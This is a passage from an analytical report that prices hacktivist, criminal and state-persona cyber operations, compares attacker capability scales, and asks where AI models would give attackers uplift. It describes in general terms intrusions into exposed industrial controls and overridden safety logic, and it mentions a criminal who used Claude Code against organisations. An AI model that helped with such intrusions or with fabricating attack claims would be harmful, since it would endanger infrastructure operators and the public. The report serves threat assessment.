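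After the theft, hacktivists' work differs from a spy's. They don't need to understand everything they have taken, because a few striking documents may be enough, and they can stop hiding once they publish. But they have to check that the documents are genuine, since a single fake could discredit the whole collection. They also have to remove anything that would identify a source and release the documents while people are interested. Volunteers can help, since reading and translating files doesn't require hacking skills.

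Vu and colleagues left public leaks out of the Ukraine study because there are few to measure and their impact varies enormously. They argue that prominent leaks require committed, persistent attention, which the defacers didn't have. Some activists skip the intrusion and publish material that others have stolen. Forgery takes even less effort, and ENISA's report describes propagandists circulating false documents that they presented as leaks.

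### Picking targets and telling people about it

Hacktivists get little attention for attacking a website that nobody is trying to visit, so they choose recognisable ones. Public administration accounted for 63% of the hacktivist incidents in ENISA's data. Most of these targeted national government and municipal websites, where an attack looks like an attack on the state.

Timing matters as much. NoName057(16) attacked Belgian election infrastructure for seven days in a row after Belgium promised military equipment to Ukraine. INDOHAXSEC TEAM was active against Belgium for only three days in December 2024, around the time EU governments approved a payment to Ukraine. The IT Army often listed food delivery, entertainment and news sites at weekends, when more Russians would be at home using them. Someone has to follow the news in several countries and find suitable targets every day, and the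 IT Army's organisers seem to have struggled with this. They reused many old targets, and on some days they posted no targets.

Hacktivists also have to prove what they have done. In the Ukraine study's data, the median DDoS attack lasted about a minute and a half. Few people will notice such a brief outage, so a screenshot of it may reach a larger audience than the outage itself. Pro-Russian groups repost one another's claims, create extra channels to spread them and announce alliances to gain subscribers. They can lose that audience suddenly, as when Telegram removed more than 60 hacktivist accounts and channels in early 2025 and groups had to rebuild their following in private chats or on other platforms.

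Publicity can cost a hacktivist group more than its attacks. Suppose a small group rents ten of the cheapest DDoS services for a total of $50 a month, and one member spends two hours a day choosing targets, taking screenshots and posting. At $10 an hour, that work is worth $600 a month, or 92% of the total. If the attacks were free, the group would save 8%, while halving the member's hours would save 46%. The hours and wage are invented, but the attacks would still be the smaller cost at ten times the price.

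Falsely claiming an attack takes less effort than carrying one out. CISA says pro-Russian groups regularly make false or exaggerated claims and present minor intrusions as major breaches. Journalists who repeat these claims without checking them help the groups get noticed. NoName057(16) claimed more attacks than any other group but caused almost no confirmed outages, which Boutemeur and colleagues think supports the idea that its campaign is partly an information operation. If so, the group can benefit from announcing even a failed attack.

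### Control panels with weak passwords

Hacktivists can do harm despite the 2% figure. Since late 2023, some pro-Russian groups have also broken into industrial control systems, including ones at water plants, farms and energy companies. One of these groups, Z-Pentest, largely avoids DDoS because intrusions attract more media attention.

The intruders look for operators' control panels reachable from the internet through remote-desktop software and log in with default or easily guessed passwords. They then change settings, disable alarms or lock out the operators while recording the screen. CISA describes the method as inexpensive and easy to copy.

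Hacktivist groups can skip most of the preparation because any victim will do. They often research a victim only after they have left its systems, so that they can say whom they attacked, and they frequently get it wrong. A state that wants to shut down a particular substation in a crisis can't switch to another one with a weaker password. Volt Typhoon, for example, spent nine months working its way towards the control systems of one water utility.

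The agencies report physical damage in some cases but no injuries. Most often, victims temporarily lose sight of what the equipment is doing and have to run it by hand. Repairs can be expensive, because someone may have to reprogram the controllers while the plant stands idle. The attackers want to cause damage but often misunderstand the machinery, so they can't predict what a changed setting will do. This probably limits the harm they can do on purpose, but an attack could also injure someone by accident. The agencies don't give the number of intrusions in the advisory, so it can't be used to estimate how often they cause damage.

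### Where AI could make a difference

Simple floods of traffic already cost hacktivists little, so AI can't save them much there. It may help more with the tailored attacks that Golden Gate Institute for AI expected to grow. Boutemeur and colleagues mention reports of hacktivists using AI to intensify DDoS attacks but don't measure the effect.

The larger saving would be in publicity. An AI model could follow the news in many languages, suggest targets each morning, write the posts and keep several channels running. One organiser might then sustain a campaign that now needs a team. The model could also produce convincing screenshots of attacks that never happened. In ENISA's report, 14.3% of recorded influence operations against EU bodies and member states' public institutions used AI. That sample covers operations with suspected links to Russia rather than ordinary activists, but the work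 is similar.

More posts wouldn't necessarily bring more attention. The IT Army's readers lost interest even when its organisers posted more. If every group could constantly issue convincing claims, journalists would have a good reason to ignore them. AI might therefore increase the number of claimed attacks much faster than their political effect.

Leaks could become more common if AI lowered the skill needed for an intrusion. AI already helps activists use stolen data, as with the French-speaking hacktivist's search engine. A project like this can expose people to harassment or violence even without press coverage.

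Industrial controls are the most worrying case, although neither CISA nor ENISA documents hacktivists using AI against them. The groups already know how to get in but don't understand the equipment. A model that explained an unfamiliar control panel could help them cause deliberate damage instead of tampering haphazardly. That help would save them very little money, so an assessment based only on cost shares would miss the danger.

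## States behind activist and criminal names

Governments fund, direct or staff some of the groups that present themselves as volunteer activists or ransomware crews, mainly to hide their own role. The disguise also separates the cost of the attack from the cost of publicly claiming it. For example, intelligence officers might break into a company and wipe its machines while an invented activist group, called a persona, takes the credit. Anyone who judges the attacker by its public name then sees only the public claim, which is the cheapest part of the operation.

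There are four common arrangements, and the state pays for different things in each.

| Arrangement | Who pays for tooling | Who pays for access | Who pays for publicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona run by state officers | The state | The state | The state, with free coverage from friendly media |
| Group that a state funds or directs | Both | Mostly the group | Both |
| Group that a state tolerates | The group | The group | The group |
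| State staff committing crime for money | The state, or a criminal ransomware operator | Usually the state, through earlier official work | Nobody, or the ransomware gang through its leak site |

Tolerating a group costs the state almost nothing, but it makes the hackers less likely to be arrested, because local police ignore their attacks on foreigners. According to CISA, most pro-Russian groups consist of people who support Russia's agenda but have no direct ties to its government. Showing that Russia tolerates these groups would also require evidence that the authorities know who they are and leave them alone.

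Official labels can also be misleading. US prosecutors and CISA say that a centre set up by the Kremlin helped to run NoName057(16), the group behind the DDoSia program. If so, the group is closer to a persona run by state employees, with volunteers taking part. Yet the prosecutors call it "state-sanctioned", which sounds as if the state only tolerated it.

### What Russian military intelligence paid for

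Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) is a well-documented example of a state-funded group. It appeared soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, first flooding websites with traffic and later tampering with water systems and food plants. *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups*, a U.S. announcement from December 2025, alleges that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, "founded, funded, and directed" CARR.

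CISA and its partner agencies were more cautious that same week, judging that the GRU's Unit 74455 had "likely" supported CARR's creation and "likely" funded its DDoS tools. Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian whom prosecutors accuse of making the group's videos, pleaded not guilty in both the CARR and NoName057(16) cases. The GRU link is therefore well supported, but it is less certain how closely the GRU controlled the group.

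The indictment, *United States of America v. Victoria Eduardovna Dubranova* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), gives unusual detail about funding. It alleges that a handler called Cyber_1ce_Killer, a name associated with at least one GRU officer, paid for subscriptions to DDoS-for-hire services. In February 2024 he allegedly told members not to use one of these services until he gave the command. He also allegedly opened CARR's Instagram, Twitter and YouTube accounts and asked at least six people to promote its claims.

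The members did most of the other work. One wrote a DDoS program, and another wrote a manual on attacking industrial control systems. Dubranova managed a paid service that promoted the group's Telegram profile. After an attack on a meat plant, she promised a video within 40 minutes. On this account, the GRU paid mainly for rented DDoS traffic and publicity, while the members supplied the skills behind the more harmful attacks.

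Sometimes CARR's role was instead to publicise material that came from others. The handler allegedly sent a member 30 Ukrainian usernames and passwords to publish, and CISA reports that CARR publicised leaks from hacks attributed to Russian state groups. In the second case, professional intruders had done the work of gaining access, and CARR only had to announce the result. A leak on CARR's channel is therefore poor evidence of what its own members could do.

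In March 2024 the handler said his organisation would stop funding DDoS attacks because they did no damage, and told the group to destroy enemy systems instead. By October members were looking into fundraising to pay for a subscription. CISA thinks GRU funding probably lasted until at least September, so the handler's decision may not have been final. The group still carried out some of its most damaging attacks after his announcement. In August members allegedly shut down a Texas water system and spilled about 200,000 gallons. In November they spoiled more than 2,000 pounds of meat at the plant in California and set off an ammonia leak.

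It is unclear whether the GRU had a role in the November attack. CISA says dissatisfied CARR administrators helped found Z-Pentest in September without GRU involvement, but the indictment treats Z-Pentest as another name for CARR.

### Handala and the Iranian intelligence ministry

Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group. In March 2026 the US government seized four websites, two of them Handala's, that it says Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security used. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations*, the FBI connected the sites through their shared leak pages, Iranian IP addresses and method, which combined destructive attacks with the publication of stolen data under activist names. The ministry had used another of the sites in 2022 to claim thefts from the Albanian government.

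The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* describes a 40-page warrant covering several such identities. Private researchers had reached the same view. Khaberni's *ماذا نعرف عن مجموعة (حنظلة)؟* reports that the Israeli security company Check Point considers Handala one of several names used by a single actor. The link between Handala and the ministry is therefore strong, although most of the public evidence comes from an affidavit rather than a trial.

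Handala's best-known attack hit Stryker, an American medical technology company, in March 2026. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers wiped thousands of its systems. Tehran Times' *Handala's digital storm topples US-Israeli cyber supremacy* puts the number at 200,000 devices in 79 countries. The newspaper openly admires the group, so its figure is weak evidence of the damage. But the article shows how a persona can get free publicity.

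Accounts of the method differ too. The Department of Justice calls it a destructive malware attack, while Tehran Times says the attackers took over administrator accounts for Microsoft Intune, a service companies use to manage their devices, and used them to erase the devices. If Tehran Times is right, the attackers needed no destructive program of their own, and most of their work was gaining administrator access. In either version, writing the public claim was a small part of the work. The department says only that the persona claimed the attack, which is slightly weaker than saying the ministry carried it out.

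Other Handala operations are cheaper. Ynet's *How Iran infiltrates Israel's inner circle through aides and advisers* describes attacks on the personal devices and old cloud backups of officials' assistants, which are easier to get into than the officials' own phones. The group then mixes real but minor material with fabrications, such as documents about disputes inside Israel's security service. It also uses personal data to frighten people. By early March 2026 it had published details of about 190 people it connected with the Israeli military or government, and had told two other people by email that it had offered $250,000 for their murder.

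The Handala persona kept posting on Telegram after losing its websites, and said there that it was more than a set of internet domains (The National, 2026). Yeni Safak's *Iranian group Handala claims theft of 150GB of Israeli data* reports its claim, unconfirmed by Israel, that it put stolen court and police recordings on a website for anyone to download. A new name or website costs a state very little. Seizing a domain doesn't affect the state's trained staff or its access to victims, which are much harder to replace.

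### From CyberAv3ngers to rewritten safety controls

The US government attributes another Iranian name, CyberAv3ngers, to a different organisation, the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA, NSA and four other US agencies, makes this attribution without hedging. From November 2023, the group compromised at least 75 industrial controllers in the United States, including some at water utilities. These controllers, made by the Israeli company Unitronics, are small computers that run equipment such as pumps.

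The same advisory describes a newer campaign that has disrupted American water, energy and local government organisations since at least March 2026. The agencies attribute it to an Iranian-affiliated group and compare it with the CyberAv3ngers attacks, but don't identify CyberAv3ngers as the attacker.

The attackers got in easily because the controllers were misconfigured and reachable from the internet. They connected with the manufacturers' own programming software, much as pro-Russian hacktivists use ordinary remote-desktop programs. Their next steps took more skill. They copied the files that tell a controller how to run the plant, then altered some of them. At one victim, they left the normal instructions in place but overrode the ones that kept the equipment within safe limits. Some changes disabled shutdowns and alarms, so a plant could become unsafe without its operators knowing.

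Someone who does this has to read the controller's program and understand which parts matter. CARR's members, by contrast, mostly changed whatever settings the control panel offered. The Iranian group also seems to have prepared for longer, which opportunistic hacktivists don't need to do. The FBI links seven internet addresses to the group from January 2025, more than a year before the first disruption the agencies mention.

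### Predatory Sparrow

Predatory Sparrow presents itself as an activist group opposed to Iran's government. It claimed attacks that disrupted petrol stations across Iran in 2021 and 2023. In 2022 it published video that appeared to show molten steel spilling and starting a fire in an Iranian plant. In June 2025 it claimed an attack on Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. The attackers took about $90 million and sent it to addresses they almost certainly couldn't recover it from, according to the blockchain analysis company Elliptic.

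Many researchers suspect that Israel sponsors the group. The New York Times reported in 2021 that two unnamed US defence officials had attributed the first petrol station attack to Israel. Israel hasn't acknowledged the group, and no government has published evidence comparable to the American filings on Handala.

The operations still suggest a well-resourced group with political aims, though they don't show which one. An extortionist would be unlikely to destroy $90 million, and damaging a steel plant probably requires knowing how its production line works.

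### Spies and ransomware

States can pose as criminals as well as activists. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* concerns attacks on Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. The malware, known as WhisperGate, displayed a ransom demand but destroyed the data whether or not the victim paid. An assessor who believed the ransom note would have wrongly counted negotiation and money laundering among the attackers' costs.

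North Korean operators, by contrast, do want the money. In July 2024 the United States charged Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of the military intelligence group Andariel, over ransomware attacks on American hospitals. Prosecutors say the group used the ransoms to rent servers for spying on defence companies and government agencies. If so, the ransomware paid for part of the espionage, and the two operations' budgets have to be considered together.

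North Korean operators have also begun using other criminals' ransomware. Microsoft reported in 2025 that a group it calls Moonstone Sleet had deployed Qilin's ransomware after using only its own. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that Andariel had been inside a network from May 2024, and that someone used the same compromised account in September before the Play gang's ransomware ran. Palo Alto Networks had moderate confidence that the two groups had worked together, but couldn't tell whether Andariel had acted as an affiliate or sold its access.

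A spy who already has access to a network can extort money from the victim cheaply, because the state has paid for most of the intrusion. Using the figures in the earlier ransomware budget, such a spy would keep nearly all of the $38,400 an affiliate expects from each victim. But locking the machines reveals the intrusion and ends the spying. Deploying ransomware therefore makes most sense once the spy has nothing more to gain from the network, which could explain why an intruder might wait months before doing so.

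Some Iranian state hackers may be working with ransomware criminals for their own profit. In August 2024 US agencies warned that hackers who spied for the Iranian government were also giving ransomware affiliates access to networks in return for a share of the ransom. The FBI thought the government had probably not approved the ransomware work, partly because the hackers worried about Iranian officials monitoring their cryptocurrency.

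Researchers link the same hackers to Pay2Key, which attacked Israeli companies in 2020 and returned in 2025 as ransomware-as-a-service. The security company Morphisec reported that Pay2Key offered affiliates 80% of the ransom, up from 70%, if they supported Iran or attacked its enemies. The evidence of state involvement in the revived operation comes mostly from private researchers, so it is weaker than the evidence for Handala.

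On a $400,000 ransom, the higher share costs Pay2Key $40,000, a third of what it would otherwise keep. Pay2Key pays this only when an attack succeeds. For a state, this would be a cheap way to get more attacks on its enemies without supplying the access or labour for them. Other operators pay as much or more whoever the victim is, so the offer would probably appeal most to criminals who already sympathise with Iran or have trouble joining a better-known gang.

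### What the hacktivist label hides

Suppose a state spends $500,000 on a destructive attack: $100,000 on access, $150,000 on spreading through the network, $200,000 on preparing and causing the damage, and $50,000 on a persona to claim it. These figures are invented, as were those for the small hacktivist group that spent 92% of its budget on publicity. The next table shows how much two AI models would save each attacker.

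| AI model | Saving for the hacktivist group | Saving for the state behind a persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves the cost of publicity | 46% | 5% |
| Halves the cost of everything else | 4% | 45% |

An assessor who classifies the state's attack as "hacktivist" would use the first column of savings and rank the two models in the wrong order. The assessor would then consider tests of access, spreading and destruction unimportant for the operations where they matter most.

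Averaging over many incidents can cause the same error, even if the assessor knows that some groups are fronts. Suppose activists claim 100 attacks. Of these, 98 cost $1,000 each, divided as in the hacktivist budget, and two are state operations like the one above. Publicity averages 90% of an incident's cost but accounts for only 17% of total spending. The two state operations account for 91% of the spending and probably most of the harm. A count of incidents, such as ENISA's, is useful for estimating how often a town council will face a DDoS attack, but not for deciding which attacker skills are most dangerous.

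### A state link is not a measure of skill

A group with a government connection may still lack that government's abilities. The United States has charged officers of Unit 74455, the GRU unit linked to CARR, over the NotPetya attack, but nothing in the CARR indictment suggests that the group's own members had comparable skills. They failed to break into one Texas oil and gas facility, and their successes included moving the parts of a Florida car wash.

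*Dumb and Dumber* (Uren, 2025) argues that CARR's effects were trivial on a national scale. Uren notes that all the water CARR spilled would not have filled an Olympic swimming pool, and that the indictment puts damage at the meat plant at "more than $5,000". The damage figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because $5,000 is a legal threshold for the offence, so prosecutors did not need to estimate the full loss. The ammonia leak also forced an evacuation of more than four hours. Still, Uren's overall judgement fits the handler's complaint about the DDoS attacks.

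Even a persona that a state does run can exaggerate what it stole. In September 2025 Handala claimed to have taken 379 gigabytes from the Israeli satellite company Spacecom. Khaberni reports that the news site Cybernews examined a sample and found that the documents didn't appear sensitive. Governments and victims can also have reasons to exaggerate a state's role. A prosecutor's case looks more important if the defendant worked for a hostile state, and a company looks less careless if a state broke into it.

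### Classing each operation separately

Assessors can avoid both mistakes by classifying individual operations instead of groups. For each operation, they would record what the attackers demonstrably did in each phase and, separately, who backed them and how good the evidence is.

| Operation | Class suggested by the name | Class suggested by the attack | Backing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARR's DDoS attacks | Hacktivist | Rented disruption | GRU funding, alleged in US charges and judged likely by CISA |
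| CARR's water and food attacks | Hacktivist | Crude sabotage through exposed controls | GRU link to the group likely, role in each attack unclear |
| Attack on Stryker | Hacktivist | Destruction across a company's network | Iran's intelligence ministry, strong evidence for the persona |
| Predatory Sparrow's attack on Nobitex | Hacktivist | Theft and destruction of funds | Israel suspected, not established |
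| Play ransomware case | Criminal | Long intrusion, then extortion | Andariel, with moderate confidence in its link to Play |

An assessor can use this method without first establishing who was behind an attack. Whoever attacked Nobitex was able to move $90 million out of an exchange, and a threat model should include that skill whether or not Israel ever admits involvement. One group can also appear in several classes, as CARR does.

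An observed attack gives only a minimum estimate of what the attackers can do. The Iranian group that altered safety controls used exposed devices because they were available, and it may have better methods of access that it had no reason to use. Knowing about state backing helps an assessor judge how much capability attackers might have in reserve, and whether they could replace lost tools or keep going for years. If the evidence of backing is weak, the assessor's range of possible capability should be wide.

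The record also needs updating, because the kind of operation carried out under a name can change. According to Ynet, observers in late 2023 took Handala for ordinary hacktivists who used basic DDoS attacks. An assessor who kept that label would have been unprepared for the attack on Stryker.

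## Scales that rank attackers by capability

Classing each operation separately leaves an assessor with a long list of operations that are hard to compare. Security organisations often compare them using a scale of capability tiers, each representing a certain level of skill and resources. A tier indicates how much an attacker can spend on an operation, but two attackers in the same tier can have very different cost profiles because they spend it on different things.

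### RAND's five operational capacities

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, introduced a scale for AI developers worried about theft of their models. Its five levels of operational capacity (OC) describe the people, time and money behind an attack, and what the attackers already have when they start. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the definitions unchanged.

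| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting point | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders |
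| OC4 | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of publicly known methods | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

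The levels rank operations rather than attackers. Experienced hackers who send the same crude attack to everyone are running an OC1 operation, and a capable group's low-priority attacks count as OC2. The most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Calling a country "an OC5 actor" therefore describes what it could do if it cared enough, but is of little use in predicting its next attack.

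Even a state may find an OC5 operation expensive. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400–800 million a year on cyber operations. A $1 billion operation spread evenly over three years would take up 42–83% of that spending each year.

How much an operation can buy with its budget depends on wages. A budget of $10 million for 100 people working for a year provides $100,000 per person for both pay and purchases. At the $500,000 salary in Google's survey, pay alone would cost $50 million. At the $1,000 a month that many i-Soon hackers earned, pay would cost $1.2 million, leaving 88% of the budget for purchases. The definitions don't specify whether the budget includes pay, so two assessors could place the same operation at different levels.

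The budget covers only the operation, and anything the attackers built earlier counts as part of their starting point. This matters most for states. RAND warns against judging an attack by the price of its parts, such as $500,000 for a flaw in Chrome, because a state that already has the exploit can reuse it for much less. In the terms used earlier, the budget is closer to a marginal cost, and the starting point stands in for the fixed cost.

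OC3 includes both a criminal group of about ten people with up to $1 million and an insider, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who has much less money and expertise but can already open the files. RAND groups them together because defending against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

Grouping criminal syndicates and insiders at one level, OC3, makes sense for a company that has to stop both. It is less helpful for assessing an AI model, because one that is good at breaking into networks would help the criminals a lot but hardly help the insider. RAND's experts also rated how feasible 38 attack methods were at each level, and each rating reflects whichever attacker in the level is best at that method. The OC3 ratings therefore describe a composite attacker with both an employee's access and a criminal syndicate's hacking skills, a combination few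 real attackers have.

### The Pentagon's six tiers

An older scale comes from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, divided attackers into six tiers, grouped in pairs by what they can do with software flaws:

- Tiers I and II use known flaws. Tier I relies on other people's tools, while Tier II can write its own.
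- Tiers III and IV find new flaws. Tier IV works in larger, well-organised teams, which may be criminal or state-run.
- Tiers V and VI create flaws in products that were otherwise secure. Tier V tampers with products during design, manufacture or delivery. Tier VI can also use spies, bribery and physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

The board's example of a Tier VI method is a Soviet operation against American diplomats. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM typewriters with an altered part reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The part transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Another intelligence service tipped off the Americans, but about 25 NSA engineers still had to work six days a week, using X-rays, to find the part.

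These tiers mostly measure how an attacker gets in, so they can give odd results for operations whose main costs come later. Volt Typhoon, a state group, entered the Littleton utility through a flaw that had been public for a year, which is a Tier I or II method, and stayed in the network for 300 days. Cl0p, a criminal group that took files over a holiday weekend, ranks higher on entry method because it used zero-days, which puts it in Tier III or IV.

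The Defense Science Board anticipated part of this problem. It noted that advanced attackers use the simplest method that works, partly to hide among the many less skilled attackers and keep their best techniques secret, and that states may lend advanced techniques to proxies. It also reported that teams playing the attacker in US military exercises invariably got into the Pentagon's networks with Tier I and II methods. If simple methods are enough to enter even those networks, much of the difference between attackers must lie in what they do once inside, which the tiers describe only vaguely.

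### Separating skill from resources

STIX, a standard format for exchanging data about cyber threats, has separate scales for an attacker's skill and resources. *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* has seven grades of skill, from "none" for a novice to "strategic" for an attacker who can plant flaws through a supply chain. *6.2 Attack Resource Level* has six grades, from an individual to a government. The scales are separate because skill and resources don't always match, as with a brilliant attacker who has very little money or an unskilled one backed by a crime ring.

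Rating skill and resources separately is useful for attackers like the contractor i-Soon, which had government clients but apparently no exploits of its own. On a single scale, an assessor would have to overrate its skill or underrate its resources.

The distinction also helps describe capability uplift. A lone criminal who uses an AI model to write malware moves up the first list but stays at "individual" on the second. The two lists allow 42 combinations, which is probably too many for setting policy. RAND deliberately simplified such factors into one scale.

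The standards body OASIS (2025), which publishes STIX, also lists types of attacker, such as activist, crime syndicate and nation state. An attacker can be given more than one type, which suits a group like Handala, in which a state operates under an activist name. But none of the three lists shows which phases of an operation an attacker spends money on.

### The NCSC's forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came closer to a cost profile in January 2024, when it forecast how much AI would help attackers over the next two years. It divided attackers into three groups and made separate forecasts for activities including reconnaissance, phishing, tools, lateral movement and exfiltration.

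| Group | Reconnaissance | Phishing and passwords |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |

The NCSC expected AI to give capable states and organised crime only "minimal uplift" in malware and exploits, according to TechTarget. It was more confident that AI would help with data theft, because AI's ability to summarise quickly would probably help attackers find the most valuable material to take, according to Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI*.

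The activities correspond roughly to phases, so an assessor can see where each group could gain. To estimate the saving, the assessor also needs to know how much of its budget the group spends on each activity. For example, significant uplift in phishing is of little use to hacktivists who flood websites with traffic and don't try to steal passwords.

The groups are also broad. The second has a single forecast for ransomware affiliates and contractors like i-Soon, although affiliates put the most effort into spreading through networks and i-Soon struggled to process what it had stolen.

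In its 2025 assessment, which looks ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI for reconnaissance, phishing, vulnerability research, exploit development and processing stolen data. The emphasis on exploits differs from that of the earlier forecast, but the two don't directly contradict each other, because attackers can use AI to develop exploits even if it helps them only a little.

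The NCSC still expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones. It also thought that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. The criminal who attacked at least 17 organisations with Claude Code in 2025 does not fit that view easily. The attacks may not count as advanced, but they suggest that an attacker near the bottom of a scale can gain a great deal from AI without matching the best states.

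### Which attackers the developers have in mind

AI developers set thresholds for their own models, and a model that crosses one needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds in February 2026, but Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Developer | What a model must be able to do | Attacker assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None named, but the emphasis on scale suits someone who already attacks |
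| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | None named, and the user needs little more than a goal |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | None named |
| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | None named, but one who wants to cause damage |
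| Amazon | Help discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Moderately skilled, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Microsoft, High | Help create and carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium skill |

The thresholds that describe an attacker mostly do so by level of skill. Anthropic's also implies a purpose, as does one of Meta's, which concerns large-scale fraud. The others do not distinguish between a spy and an extortionist of equal skill.

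The capabilities named in the thresholds still fit some attackers better than others. The Frontier Model Forum found that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign. That fits Cl0p, which needs a new flaw for each campaign, much better than an affiliate who buys access from a broker. Only Anthropic's threshold mentions intrusions that are hard to detect, and none mentions sorting stolen files, negotiating a ransom or keeping access for years. A model could become very good at reading a ministry's stolen mail without crossing most of these thresholds, although Google DeepMind's wording is general enough to cover that skill if the harm were severe.

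The forum's advice on threat modelling could fill some of these gaps. It recommends that developers specify the attacker in each scenario and link each threat to particular tests. One test it gives as an example is SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes software bugs. That skill may be relevant to writing exploits, but the test provides no evidence about stealth or negotiation.

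The Frontier Model Forum also leaves open whether developers should worry more about small gains for many novices or a large gain for one attacker who can do great harm. A threshold based on a single user's skill can't settle this, because it doesn't include the number of users.

### Three crews on one scale

We can use the budgets worked out earlier to place three criminal or activist operations on RAND's scale. The operations are hypothetical, but some of the prices come from real markets.

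| Operation | Total cost | Level | Where the money goes | Skills it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacktivists who hire DDoS services for a month | $650 | OC1 | 92% publicity | Picking targets and getting noticed |
| Ransomware affiliate attacking one company | $11,900 | OC2, or just above | 54% access, 42% labour | Exploring an unfamiliar network, negotiating |
| Mass-exploitation crew attacking 120 organisations | $740,000 | OC3 | 68% exploit | Finding a flaw, using it reliably on many servers |

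Attackers at a higher level of this scale do different work from those below them and may lack some of their skills. The ransomware affiliate doesn't need the hacktivists' talent for publicity, and the mass-exploitation crew can manage without much of the affiliate's skill at moving through networks.

Attackers at the same level can differ just as much. A ransomware crew that pays $113,275 for access to a large company is also at OC3, but it has to work through that company's network by hand. A state's OC4 operation to read diplomats' mail needs linguists and analysts, while an OC4 operation to prepare for sabotage needs people who understand pumps and circuit breakers.

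A tier sets a maximum budget but doesn't show how the money is divided, which is needed to work out what an AI model would save. A budget of $740,000 would pay for either one mass-exploitation campaign or about 62 of the affiliate's attacks. A model that halved the cost of the exploit would save 34% of the budget for the campaign but nothing on the affiliate's attacks, while one that halved the price of access would save 27% on the attacks and nothing on the campaign.

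The example also shows that an operation's level can depend on whether the assessor costs the whole campaign or each victim separately. The mass-exploitation campaign costs about $6,200 for each of its 120 victims, roughly half of what the affiliate spends, and would be at OC2 by that measure. RAND has less need to settle this because its scale concerns attacks on one AI developer at a time, but an assessor who applies the scale to attackers with many victims has to choose between the two measures.

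### What tiers do well

Tiers are simple, and people can use them even when they disagree about the details of an attack. Each of RAND's five security levels describes the defences likely to stop operations at the matching OC level, so a developer can say which attackers it is prepared for and an outsider can ask whether that is enough. It would be hard for a company to base a public commitment on dozens of cost profiles. Risk modellers also need common definitions, and the non-profit SaferAI uses the OC levels to describe attackers in its models.

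Tiers are also a better guide to capability uplift than cost shares. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 methods likely to be infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. If an AI model enabled a criminal group to use one of those methods, the change could be serious even though the group had spent nothing on it before.

The ratings are less useful at the two ends of the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered several methods feasible even for OC1 attackers, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. These methods work because the defender has made a mistake, so an attacker's tier is a poor guide to who will use them. RAND's experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones. Those ratings are also the hardest to check, because national security experts told RAND that the public never learns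 of most highly resourced state attacks.

An assessor can record the tier and the profile together, as in "OC3, with two-thirds of the budget spent on one exploit". This label is still short, and it distinguishes the attacker from a ransomware crew.

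## What risk models built around specific attackers find

A tier or cost profile describes an attacker but doesn't estimate the harm they do. SaferAI tries to estimate that harm, and how much AI adds to it, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). The study covers nine scenarios, each combining an attacker from RAND's scale with a kind of victim and a method of attack.

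### Nine scenarios and four factors

| Attacker | Attack | Victim | Modelled risk with the AI of late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Phishing, then altering an invoice to redirect a payment | Small businesses, regional banks | Rises most |
| OC2 | Buying passwords, stealing data and threatening to publish it | Healthcare providers, law firms, schools | Rises |
| OC2 | Phishing for passwords and selling the access | Small and medium businesses | Rises |
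| OC3 | DDoS, sometimes with a ransom demand | Banks, retailers, internet companies | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium businesses | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies | Falls |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A regional electricity utility | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A multi-state electricity utility | Rises |
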